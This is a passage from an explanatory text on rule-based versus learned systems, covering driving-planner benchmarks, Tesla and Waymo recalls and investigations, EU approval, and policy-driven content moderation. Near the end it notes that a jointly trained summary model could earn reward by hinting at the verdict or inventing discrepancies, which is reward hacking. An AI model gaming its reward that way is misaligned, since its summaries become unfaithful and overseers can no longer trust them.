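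Look tuned the planners' cost weights and safety margins by random search on a different dataset, nuScenes. It used the same settings on HUGSIM, so the high scores don't come from fitting the rules to the test. Among learned models evaluated on the same scenarios, only WA-JEPA, at 44.9, scored higher than the best textbook planner. WA-JEPA led in the easy scenarios (79.8 against 71.0) but trailed in the second-hardest group (30.6 against 34.8).

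### Where the gain came from and where it vanished

The benefit of the best textbook planner depended on what the inserted cars did.

| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| Same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| Several types | 21.1 | 30.9 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |
| Steering at the planner's car | 13.9 | 12.9 |

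UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, even though UniAD's perception had often detected it. The textbook planner hit the car in only 13, because it marks most standing cars as obstacles and searches for a path around them. It also compares its planned position with the forecast position of every moving car, so it makes room for oncoming traffic or waits.

The gain vanished when another car steered at the planner's car. UniAD's forecasts don't anticipate such a turn, so the textbook planner checks its path against a wrong prediction. In the scenarios where the textbook planner lost most, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already passed when the other car arrived. The textbook planner also left the route more often in turns, because UniAD's road areas often miss the branch that the car should take.

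The textbook planner's slower driving explains only part of the result. It reached 2.2 m/s after one second, compared with 3.5 m/s for UniAD's planner. But it gained the most, 14.6 points, in scenarios where the two drove at nearly the same speed, and gained only 4.0 points where it was much slower.

The swap also helps find the cause of a crash. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131 runs, both planners hit a car, and the experiment can't show whether perception or planning was at fault. Running the planners on the simulator's true object positions would help distinguish perception errors from planning errors, but Look did not test this.

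UniAD's planner can also use internal features that the textbook planners never receive. It lost because of excess error, meaning it had not learned to use that information well.

This is strong evidence about one planner in one model. It doesn't show that rules would beat a better learned planner, and WA-JEPA's higher score suggests that some learned systems now outperform rules. HUGSIM doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which favours planners that swing out around obstacles. nuPlan does penalise it, and there the winning combination scored 81.6 on Val14 with recorded traffic, while a lattice planner that followed the mapped route scored 90.0.

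Look's open-loop results differ from those of 2023. On nuScenes, the best textbook planner's path was on average 0.735 metres from the human's, compared with 0.947 metres for UniAD's planner. A coarse test found collisions in more of the textbook planner's plans than UniAD's (0.75% against 0.28%), but a stricter test found them in fewer (0.14% against 0.53%).

### Planners that combine rules and learning

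Many of the highest scores on nuPlan come from hybrid systems. Diffusion Planner is a network that learned from human driving. Refining its output with rules raised its Val14 score from 82.8 to 92.9 in reactive traffic and from 89.9 to 94.3 in recorded traffic.

Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) built a more general hybrid in *Mosaic*. PDM-Closed and FlowDrive*, a learned planner with its own added processing, each propose a path. A shared check rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds. A scoring rule chooses between the paths if both pass, and the car brakes hard in a straight line if neither does. Without retraining either planner, Mosaic scored 94.18 on Val14 in reactive traffic, compared with 92.96 for FlowDrive* and 92.12 for PDM-Closed.

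Mosaic caused 16 collisions in the 1,118 scenarios, while FlowDrive* and PDM-Closed each caused 25 on their own. A stricter collision check accounts for this improvement. The two planners' original check worked only below 5 m/s and braked at about 4 m/s². Le Large and colleagues made it work at any speed and raised the braking to 8 m/s². With that change alone, FlowDrive*'s collisions fell to 15 and PDM-Closed's to 17. Without any check, Mosaic caused 40.

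Combining the planners also reduced the number of scenarios with a score of zero to 17, compared with 23 and 28 for the two planners when each used the stricter check. On interPlan, a set of 80 unusual scenarios, Mosaic scored 54.1 and the better of its two planners scored 44.1. More than a third of that gain came from ten scenarios with crashed cars in the road, where each planner alone scored zero and Mosaic scored 29.8. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were so few scenarios.

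An auditor can use Mosaic's log to see which planner's path the car followed, which paths the check rejected, and why, but not why FlowDrive* proposed a path. The scoring weights are easy to edit, but halving or doubling the two main ones changed the overall score by at most 0.33 points. That small change doesn't show whether the car's individual decisions followed the edit, so an auditor would still need a rule-edit test that compares those decisions one by one.

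### Traffic that follows the planner's own formula

Rule-based planners may owe part of their success to nuPlan's simulated traffic. Karnchanachari and colleagues themselves warned that simulating the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model might unfairly favor planners based on the same model.

The formula keeps each car on the centre line of its lane and makes it react only to the vehicle ahead. Cars driven this way seldom do anything sudden, so PDM-Closed is usually right to predict that they will carry on as they are. Planners trained on recordings of human driving are at a disadvantage, because the traffic in the test differs from the traffic they learned from. *CaRL* (2025) reports that such planners score between 85 and 90 with recorded traffic but have difficulty adapting to the formula's cars.

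*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formula with a network that generates more human-like traffic, in which cars nudge around obstacles, change lanes and give way at junctions. It tests planners on a random set of scenarios and on a hard set.

| Planner | Random set: formula traffic | Random set: learned traffic | Hard set: formula traffic | Hard set: learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
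| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Replay of the human drive | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The rule-based planners' scores fell and most of the learned planners' scores rose. This reversed the ranking on the hard set, but PDM-Closed kept a lead of about two points on the random set. Replaying what the human driver did scored only 75.9 on the random set (last row), which shows how much the formula's traffic differs from real traffic.

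The new traffic may also be biased, because it imitates human driving, as Diffusion Planner and PlanTF do. This could inflate their scores, just as the formula inflates PDM-Closed's. Cars that interact little with the planner's car also repeat their recorded movements, which helps the replayed drive. Shared assumptions can't fully explain the earlier results, because PDM-Closed scored 93 on Val14 with recorded traffic, where no car followed the formula.

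Peng and colleagues did not test Diffusion Planner with its rule-based refinement. On Val14, the refinement added about 10 points when a formula controlled the other cars and about 4 when they replayed recorded traffic, so part of its benefit may come from helping a network cope with cars that drive unrealistically.

Real traffic can also violate the formula's assumptions. *HetroD* (2026) tested rule-based planners on drone recordings of streets that cars share with motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians. The Intelligent Driver Model scored 68, down from 85 on nuPlan, and its rate of at-fault collisions rose from 1.6% to 7.4%. It hit two-wheelers and pedestrians from the side about four times as often as from the front, as expected from a formula that responds only to the vehicle ahead. The comparison includes no learned planner, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better.

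### Planners that learn by trial and error

Planners can also learn by **reinforcement learning** instead of by imitating people. The planner drives in simulation, and training adjusts its weights to earn more reward, for example for reaching a destination without a collision. CaRL, which was trained this way, scored 90.6 on Val14 in reactive traffic. GigaFlow scored 93.8, just behind Mosaic, so a learned planner has now beaten PDM-Closed even in the traffic that favours rules. GigaFlow was trained entirely through **self-play**, in which copies of one planner control all the cars, without using nuPlan's recordings.

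That took ten days of training and 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, according to Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). They consider Val14 too easy because a planner can do well by following its lane and checking for collisions. They selected 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction between cars and another 1,000 at random from Waymo's recordings, and tested each planner with eight kinds of traffic.

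In the interactive scenes, with traffic driven by the formula, the paper's own self-play planner scored 46.7 and PDM-Closed scored 24.0. In the random scenes, PDM-Closed scored higher, 63.7 to 58.8. The interactive set is especially hard for PDM-Closed because a car scores zero unless it reaches its goal, and the selection favoured scenes where that requires a turn or a lane change, which PDM-Closed can't make.

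The self-play planner almost never caused a collision when the other cars were copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times as high when the formula controlled them, and much longer training didn't fix this. Learned planners can therefore also depend on other cars behaving as they did in training. A hybrid that used PDM-Closed by default and switched to the self-play planner when all 15 of PDM-Closed's candidate paths scored zero came first in 15 of the 16 combinations of scenes and traffic.

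Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a planner whose driving style developers can change without retraining. During training, it received ten weights for how much each part of the reward counted, such as comfort or avoiding collisions, and these weights varied from one drive to the next. It learned to adjust its driving to them, so a developer can later set the weights for a cautious, normal or aggressive style. The planner reached its goal most often with the aggressive setting, but also collided most often. It collided slightly more often with the cautious setting than with the normal one, possibly because hesitating in dense traffic provokes dangerous situations. A developer can change the ten weights as quickly as the time gap in the Intelligent Driver Model, but has to run simulations to find out what following distance they produce.

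## Changing a driving rule on public roads

Nobody can rerun the same encounter on a public road with a different planner, so the best evidence about how driving rules work and change comes from regulators' files. A US carmaker that finds a safety defect must report the defect and its remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). This counts as a recall even if the remedy is a software download. One such report from Tesla and one from Waymo describe the faulty behaviour in enough detail to show roughly what caused it.

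### A rule with seven conditions

Where every road into an intersection has a stop sign, US drivers must stop completely, but many only slow to a crawl. In October 2020 Tesla released a "rolling stop" function that did the same. It was part of the test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's system for driving under a human driver's supervision. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car would roll through only if all of these conditions held:

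1. The function was on in the car's FSD settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had sufficient visibility.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. The report contains no code, but the logic has the same form as the camera gate's rule:

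```
if all seven conditions hold:  continue at up to 5.6 mph
else:                          stop completely
```

Conditions 4 to 6 depend on perception. If the cameras missed a cyclist behind a parked van, the software would treat condition 5 as met, and the car could roll. Other parts of the software also define exactly what words such as "relevant" and "sufficient" mean. Someone who read the list would know Tesla's policy but couldn't predict what the car would do in every case.

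Tesla met NHTSA on January 10 and 19, 2022, to discuss the function, and decided on January 20 to disable it. The company planned to start releasing the update, firmware 2021.44.30.15, in early February. The recall covered 53,822 cars. In the simplified rule above, disabling the function means deleting the first line, so that the car always stops. This needs no retraining. An auditor could check the change with a rule-edit test at an empty all-way stop on a quiet street. A car with the function switched on should roll through before the update and stop after it.

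Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the function. The cars had done what the engineers specified, and the defect was in the specification. That makes it easy to say who was responsible, because nobody could blame a quirk of training. But the function had been on the road for nearly 15 months before the first of those meetings, even though removing it took only about two weeks.

### Stop signs in an end-to-end network

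Around 2023, Tesla scrapped its explicit, modular driving code in favour of an end-to-end network. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy as saying that the company had preferred the modular system because it was much easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult".

In such a network, the car's behavior at a stop sign depends on weights learned largely from examples of human driving. The network has no list of seven conditions and no entry for 5.6 mph. If the drivers in the examples often roll through empty intersections, a network that imitates them will tend to do the same, although nobody decided that it should.

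Engineers who want the car to make full stops could choose training examples in which people stop completely, or reward full stops in simulation. Both methods require retraining the network and then testing it in many other situations. Engineers could instead add a hand-written check that overrides the network, which would make the system a hybrid. Elluswamy's remarks don't make clear whether Tesla has kept any such checks. NHTSA still refers to an FSD feature called "Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control", but the name doesn't show whether hand-written code or learned weights control it.

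### Red lights and wrong lanes

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by cars using FSD. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), counts 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. It estimates that 2,882,566 cars have the system.

Most of the reports describe one of two kinds of violation. In some, the car entered an intersection against a red light, occasionally after stopping for it. In others, it moved into an oncoming lane, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn the wrong way into a road despite the signs. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there, but doesn't say how. Tesla may have corrected a map, written an exception for that intersection or retrained the network. Retraining could have changed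 how cars behave at all other intersections, whereas a local exception would not have.

By December 3, 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports that Tesla had filed under a federal crash-reporting order, and 4 media reports. That day it sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which contained eleven sets of questions, with answers due on January 19, 2026. For every crash, NHTSA requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It must include how the system classified the traffic signal, whether that classification was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and the car's planned action.

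With such a timeline, investigators could distinguish a car that mistook red for green from one that recognised the red light and drove on anyway. In a pipeline, that would show whether the fault lay before or after the interface. It may not locate the fault in an end-to-end network, because the colour on the driver's screen could be a side output, like the concepts that the most accurate bird model in Koh and colleagues' study learned to predict but didn't have to use. The screen could then correctly show red even if the braking didn't depend on that output.

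The December letter appears to be the latest official document in the case, and NHTSA does not seem to have published any finding. A September article on the Chinese news portal Sina, *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), still describes the 2.88 million cars as under investigation.

The reports don't show that Tesla's architecture caused the violations. The investigation covers every version of FSD, including beta versions from before the end-to-end network. The reports are also counts, not rates, so they can't show whether violations became more or less common after the switch. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles driven with FSD on and off, which would help in calculating rates. Because a human driver must supervise FSD, the investigation focuses on whether drivers had enough warning to step in, a question that arises with any design.

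NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that on October 9, 2026, the agency began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, about 1,000 vehicles, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence attached to the petition was three links to videos. Capping a car's speed takes one line of code, but the rule works only if the interface indicates whether the zone is active, which can depend on the time of day or on a flashing light.

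Outsiders have little chance of tracing individual crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) questions how much the public can learn from federal crash records, because the published versions are redacted.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on its side. Other drivers generally have to stay where they are until the lights go off and the arm folds back. In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove past them too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives this sequence:

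| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | First version of a software release with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| September 22 | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes while the stop arm is still out |
| September 25 to November 14 | Police or schools issue 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault |
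| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and identify the cause |
| October 30 | A safety committee decides to send out a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule |
| November 5 to 17 | All 3,067 affected vehicles receive the hotfix |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall report |

The software already had what Waymo describes as features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. If the software calculated that a car might be blocking one, the car could move on to clear the way. With the new prediction method, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting at a stopped school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on. The features had not caused this problem before.

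Suppose, for example, that the rule is to move on whenever there is at least a 50% chance that a priority vehicle is waiting for the car to move. The old method estimates a 30% chance for a bus that is picking up children, so the car stays. The new method may be more accurate on average, but it estimates a 60% chance for this bus, so the car goes even though the rule hasn't changed.

Waymo's hotfix stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying put for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, but did not bring back the old prediction method. In a written rule layer, this change would be a higher-priority exception, like those that Catala programmers attach to a general rule of tax law. The first vehicles got the hotfix six days after the committee's decision and the last ones after 18 days. Finding the problem took longer, with 38 days between the first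 known case and the decision.

Waymo could say which release introduced the fault, which change caused it and which existing features it had affected. It could explain this because prediction and the decision to give way are distinct enough for engineers to describe how one affected the other. No public explanation of the red lights in Joppa is as specific. However, outsiders can't rerun the two releases to check Waymo's account.

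The same recall also shows that a readable rule guarantees little about how the car will behave. Someone comparing the give-way features before and after the August release might have found no difference. The features had a different effect because their input had changed, which is the same coupling problem as with the braking rule tuned to a faulty distance detector. Waymo doesn't say whether the features are hand-written or whether the new prediction method is learned, but its later description of the system assigns prediction to a neural network. To catch such a fault before release, engineers would need to run the complete new software on many school-bus encounters and check that the car stays stopped until the arm folds back.

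### Violations after the hotfix

The Austin school district reported five more violations in November 2025, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), and one on December 1, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. Some of the November violations could have involved cars that had not yet received the hotfix, but the later ones could not have.

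Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA announced a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on November 9, 2026. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the hotfix was on every affected vehicle. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not concluded that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the public version of the filing hides the total number of incidents, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

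The best-documented later case had a different cause from the one in the recall report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus coming the other way. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

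The hotfix changed how the software ranks two aims, but no ranking would help a car that has received a false description of the bus. This is like the mistranslated tax cases, in which a wrong filing status goes into a correct calculation. In Austin, the interface was a single yes-or-no answer from a human assistant, and no further safeguard stopped the car from acting on a wrong answer. Investigators could easily trace the error because they had the question, the answer and video evidence. It is harder to explain why the assistant got it wrong or why the car accepted the answer.

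The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for this or the other Austin incidents. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. The board has also looked into a violation on March 25, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The board can recommend changes but can't enforce them. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told Claims Journal (2026) that the company is confident its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. The five drivers in Austin make that claim easier to believe, but observations from one street on one morning are weak evidence about rates.

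Waymo has since had to use a much blunter remedy for another fault. It recalled 4,488 robotaxis after 11 cases in which cars entered closed freeway lanes (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). With no final fix available, the company is keeping its cars off freeways altogether. This restriction is easy to state and check, and it works even if nobody yet knows how to make the cars handle closed lanes correctly, but it also keeps them out of open freeway lanes.

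### How Waymo's cars decide now

Waymo's cars use three main learned components. The first combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It produces a list of objects and **embeddings**, strings of learned numbers that people can't read directly. The second, which handles rare scenes, is a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes are clear, for example, this model can prompt the car to turn round. The third component uses the output of the first two to predict what other road users will do and propose paths for the car. Waymo explained in December 2025 that training adjusts all three components to reduce errors in the third one's output.

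The system therefore has two interfaces, the embeddings and the list of objects. The embeddings carry details that the list would leave out. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that driving involves "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer" as a set of variables. Engineers who know what was on the street can check the list to see whether the first component found it. But a path can also depend on the embeddings, so the list won't fully explain why the car took that path.

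A separate validation layer, which Waymo calls AI-based, then checks every proposed path. In August 2026 Waymo said the layer draws on reinforcement learning and on reasoning inspired by generative AI. The constraint "stay stopped while the stop arm is out" may be a written sentence, but the layer appears to rely at least partly on learning to detect whether a plan violates it, so it could miss a violation or flag a plan that complies.

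The school-bus cases make this a practical concern, because a check against traffic law should prevent a car from passing a stopped school bus. Waymo doesn't mention the layer in its recall report, so an outsider can't tell whether it didn't cover school buses in autumn 2025 or covered them and still let the paths through.

Many changes to how the cars drive now come from data instead of edits. Waymo's Critic model flags poor driving in the fleet's records. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the driving model on them, tests the retrained model in simulation and releases it after a safety review. Waymo doesn't say how long each cycle takes, or whether the school-bus hotfix involved any retraining.

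Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers over more than 100 million miles. That result reflects the whole service, including its sensors, maps, remote assistants and choice of streets, so it doesn't show how much the validation layer or the list of objects contributes.

### The case for a single network

Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, trains a single network for the whole driving task. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, contrasts this with the classical method, which divides the problem into components and engineers most of them by hand. Wayve argues that its network adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions. Tesla and Wayve also stress that their designs are simple, and expect them to win because, as Sutton argued, general methods improve most as computation grows.

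The argument that a network can reuse what it learned elsewhere in a new city is plausible for skills such as merging or passing a delivery van. It is weaker for traffic laws that differ from place to place. A network trained to treat a stopped bus one way needs new examples or an instruction to follow a different law across a border. With a rule layer, engineers could add a rule for the new jurisdiction, provided the perception system outputs all the information the rule needs.

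Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single large network is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. He stressed speed and accuracy, and Understanding AI adds that such a system is hard to prove safe. His colleague Dragomir Anguelov pointed out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, not how many parts it has, so Waymo's three components count as end-to-end in that sense. Wayve's diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI says that both sides probably exaggerate their differences, and that Waymo's rivals probably do so partly because investors like the idea of a radically new approach.

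Road records can't settle the dispute yet. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo adds lidar, radar and detailed maps, and Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor. Most Teslas using FSD have a supervising driver, who prevents some mistakes and may cause others. Any of these factors could explain a difference in crash rates between the two companies. A fair comparison would keep sensors, roads and supervision the same and change only the driving software, as Look did in simulation by swapping UniAD's planner.

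### Why European approval tests behaviour

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly steps in after something has gone wrong. In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 is the main text for driverless vehicles such as shuttles and robotaxis. It sets requirements for the vehicle's behavior in traffic, including obeying local traffic rules, and leaves the choice of architecture to the manufacturer.

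European countries apply UN Regulation No. 157 to systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. At 60 km/h, the regulation normally requires the car to stay at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres, behind the vehicle in front. An examiner can measure that gap on a test track in the same way whether it comes from the time-gap setting in the Intelligent Driver Model or from a network's weights.

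One reason to test behaviour is that traffic law governs what vehicles do, and a requirement written for one mechanism would be meaningless for another. Requiring every car to have a readable stop-sign rule, for example, would exclude a network that always stops and admit a car whose rule is correct but whose cameras miss the sign. The school-bus recall is another reason, because an inspector who read only the give-way features could have approved them. The fault would have appeared only when those features ran with the new prediction method.

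As Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua pointed out, no practical number of behaviour tests can demonstrate a very low failure rate. A car that wrongly drives past a stopped bus once in several thousand encounters would almost certainly pass a track test with ten. In addition to driving tests, the EU procedure therefore requires assessors to examine the manufacturer's safety case, its procedures for managing safety and any simulations it offers as evidence. The manufacturer must also report on how the vehicles perform in service.

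Approval also affects how fast a rule can change. Under UN Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer must assess before each software update whether it affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, the approval may need an extension before the update is released. An engineer could delete the rolling stop as quickly in Europe as in the United States, but the European paperwork might take longer than the edit. The same check applies to a new prediction method, where the hard part is recognising that an update to one component will change what the car does at a school bus.

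## Content moderation with a written policy as input

Content moderation means deciding which posts, images and advertisements may stay on a platform. Platforms write long policies for this and revise them often. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. Older automated systems use a network trained on examples labelled according to the policy. Newer systems take the policy text itself as an input, so in principle anyone who can edit the text can change the decisions.

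### Learning the policy from labelled examples

A gaming forum might want to remove posts about cheating. In the older design, moderators apply the forum's policy to several thousand posts and label each one "keep" or "remove". Engineers then use these examples to train a classifier, a network that assigns each post to a category. The classifier is an end-to-end system because it learns from only the posts and labels, not the policy text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier has to infer the policy from what the removed posts have in common and how they differ from the others.

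Such classifiers are fast, cheap to run and often accurate, but updating them for a new policy is slow. If the forum decides to allow cheats for single-player games, some of the "remove" labels become wrong, and people have to find and relabel those examples before engineers can retrain and retest the classifier.

Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), who work at Meta, write in *Summarize, Judge, Refine* that this process typically takes weeks and that platforms maintain hundreds of policies. A new policy is even harder because there are few known violations to learn from at first.

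### Giving the model the policy with each post

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models that anyone can download. Each model takes a policy and a piece of text, writes out its reasoning, and gives a decision. A forum could start with the policy "Remove posts that explain how to cheat" and later add "in multiplayer games". The edit takes seconds and applies from the next post onward.

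One network interprets both the post and the policy, as in the direct design for tax questions. OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. OpenAI says it can update a policy in this tool faster than it could retrain a classifier, but doesn't say how much faster. For new products, OpenAI often starts with a strict policy and adjusts the policy as it learns more about the risks.

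In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out that changing a written policy still requires people to draft the new wording, evaluate it and try it out before using it. They also argue that a written instruction can't guarantee how a model will behave, partly because the model's developer may have given it other instructions that take priority. Their position paper reports no experiments of its own.

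One of the two limits OpenAI names for gpt-oss-safeguard is that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate, especially on complex risks. *BELLS-O* (2026) gives some independent support for this. In ten of its 11 categories of harmful content, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model detected less than Qwen3Guard, a guard trained on a fixed list of harms. The gap was 71% against 85% in one of these categories and less than half a percentage point in another. The support is limited because Qwen3Guard ran in its strict mode and detection rates don't count harmless posts that a system wrongly flags.

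The second limit is the computing power required. The larger model, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, has 117 billion weights and needs a high-end data-centre chip, according to its model card. OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to pick out content that might be a problem and runs its own reasoning model only on that, in some cases after the user has already received a reply. Even so, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all the computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

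OpenAI does not appear to have released a successor, but other developers have published models that accept a policy as input, and general-purpose models can do the same job. Majumdar and colleagues tested several on 4,000 Bluesky posts that team members had labelled by hand. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Bluesky's system wrongly flagged no posts but found only 12% of the violations. These figures are imprecise because only 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the rules.

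Adding detailed rules to the policy's short definition of each label roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Checking all 4,000 posts with Gemini and the full policy cost about $49, or 1.2 cents a post. At that price, checking every post on Bluesky, about 3.7 million a day in 2025, would cost about $45,000 a day.

Specialized safety models did worse than general ones. Meta's Llama Guard learned a fixed list of harms during training. On the random posts, it scored 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in its input, while its general-purpose base model scored 0.44. Shieldstral, trained to accept different policies, scored 0.13 because it flagged a third of the random posts, while its base model scored 0.35. Majumdar and colleagues did not change the policy during the test to see whether the decisions would change too, and they describe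 that as an open question.

### A written summary between the content and the judge

Ahmed and colleagues built a pipeline to find misleading advertisements, meaning those whose landing page doesn't deliver what the ad promises. The pipeline's interface is ordinary prose.

1. A content model takes in the ad's text, images and video, together with the landing page. It writes one summary of what the ad promises and another of what the page contains, each 200 to 400 words long.
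2. A policy model receives the two summaries and a short written policy, and answers "misleading" or "not misleading". It has no access to the ad itself.

The team trained the models on about 120,000 ads, mostly labelled by a larger model, and tested them on about 2,000 that specialists had checked. The main measure was F1 on legitimate ads. Precision is the share of ads the system passes that really are legitimate, recall is the share of legitimate ads that it passes, and

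F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| System | F1, legitimate ads | F1, misleading ads |
|---|---|---|
| One model with the policy in its prompt, no training | 64.1 | 91.8 |
| One model, fine-tuned end to end | 75.3 | 92.9 |
| Two models, no training | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Two models, only the policy model trained | 74.2 | 92.5 |
| Two models trained together, with synthetic summaries | 79.3 | 93.7 |

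Replacing the ad with two summaries lowered the score by about one point compared with end-to-end training. That is a small drop given that the policy model receives no images, and it may be noise, since the paper gives no margin of error.

Joint training then put the split system four points ahead. The content model writes 16 versions of its summaries for each ad. A version earns a reward of 1 if the policy model reaches the right answer from it and 0 if not, and training makes the rewarded versions more likely. The policy model then trains on the improved summaries, and the cycle repeats. After three rounds, the split system passed 80.5% of legitimate ads, while the end-to-end model passed 73.9%. Both caught about the same share of misleading ads.

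Some of this gain may come from synthetic data rather than joint training. The policy model also learned from summaries that another model wrote by altering descriptions of real ads, for example by adding a false promise. These summaries added only half a point when the content model stayed fixed, but the team never tried joint training without them. F1 on legitimate ads fell from 74.8 after the first round to 72.3 after the second, then rose to 79.3 after the third.

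Joint training also makes the two models depend on each other. The content model learns to mention whatever helps with the current policy, so its summaries may leave out details that a new policy would need. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the content model could earn it by hinting at the verdict or inventing a discrepancy in its summary, much as concept scores can leak information. Ahmed and colleagues describe an additional reward for faithful summaries but did not use it because they considered a penalty for drifting too far from the original model sufficient. They report no measurement of faithfulness, so an auditor would need to compare each summary with its ad before relying on it.

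With this design, changing a policy takes less work, mainly because engineers have less to retrain. The policy model works only with text, so it could be smaller than a model that processes video, although the experiment used the same large model for every role. The policy model still needs training, since the untrained two-model system was no better than a single untrained model.

Ahmed and colleagues also trained a version without known violations, using real legitimate ads and synthetic misleading ones. It scored 78.2, a point below the full system, which suggests that a platform could launch a new policy before collecting violations. But the experiment covered one task under one policy that never changed. A platform could edit the policy text in the prompt, but the team did not test whether a model trained under the old wording would follow the new one.

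### Changing decisions by relabelling past cases

A platform can also keep its policy as a library of decided cases. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote. It handles posts that stir up hostility between men and women and sorts them into four levels of risk.

A network called NoteCap first reduces each post to a structured summary that quotes the most suspicious phrases word for word. A second network turns the summary into an embedding. The program then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 that human moderators have labelled. Each case counts as one vote for its label if its similarity to the post reaches a threshold set for that case. The post gets the label with the most votes, or goes to a person if no case qualifies.

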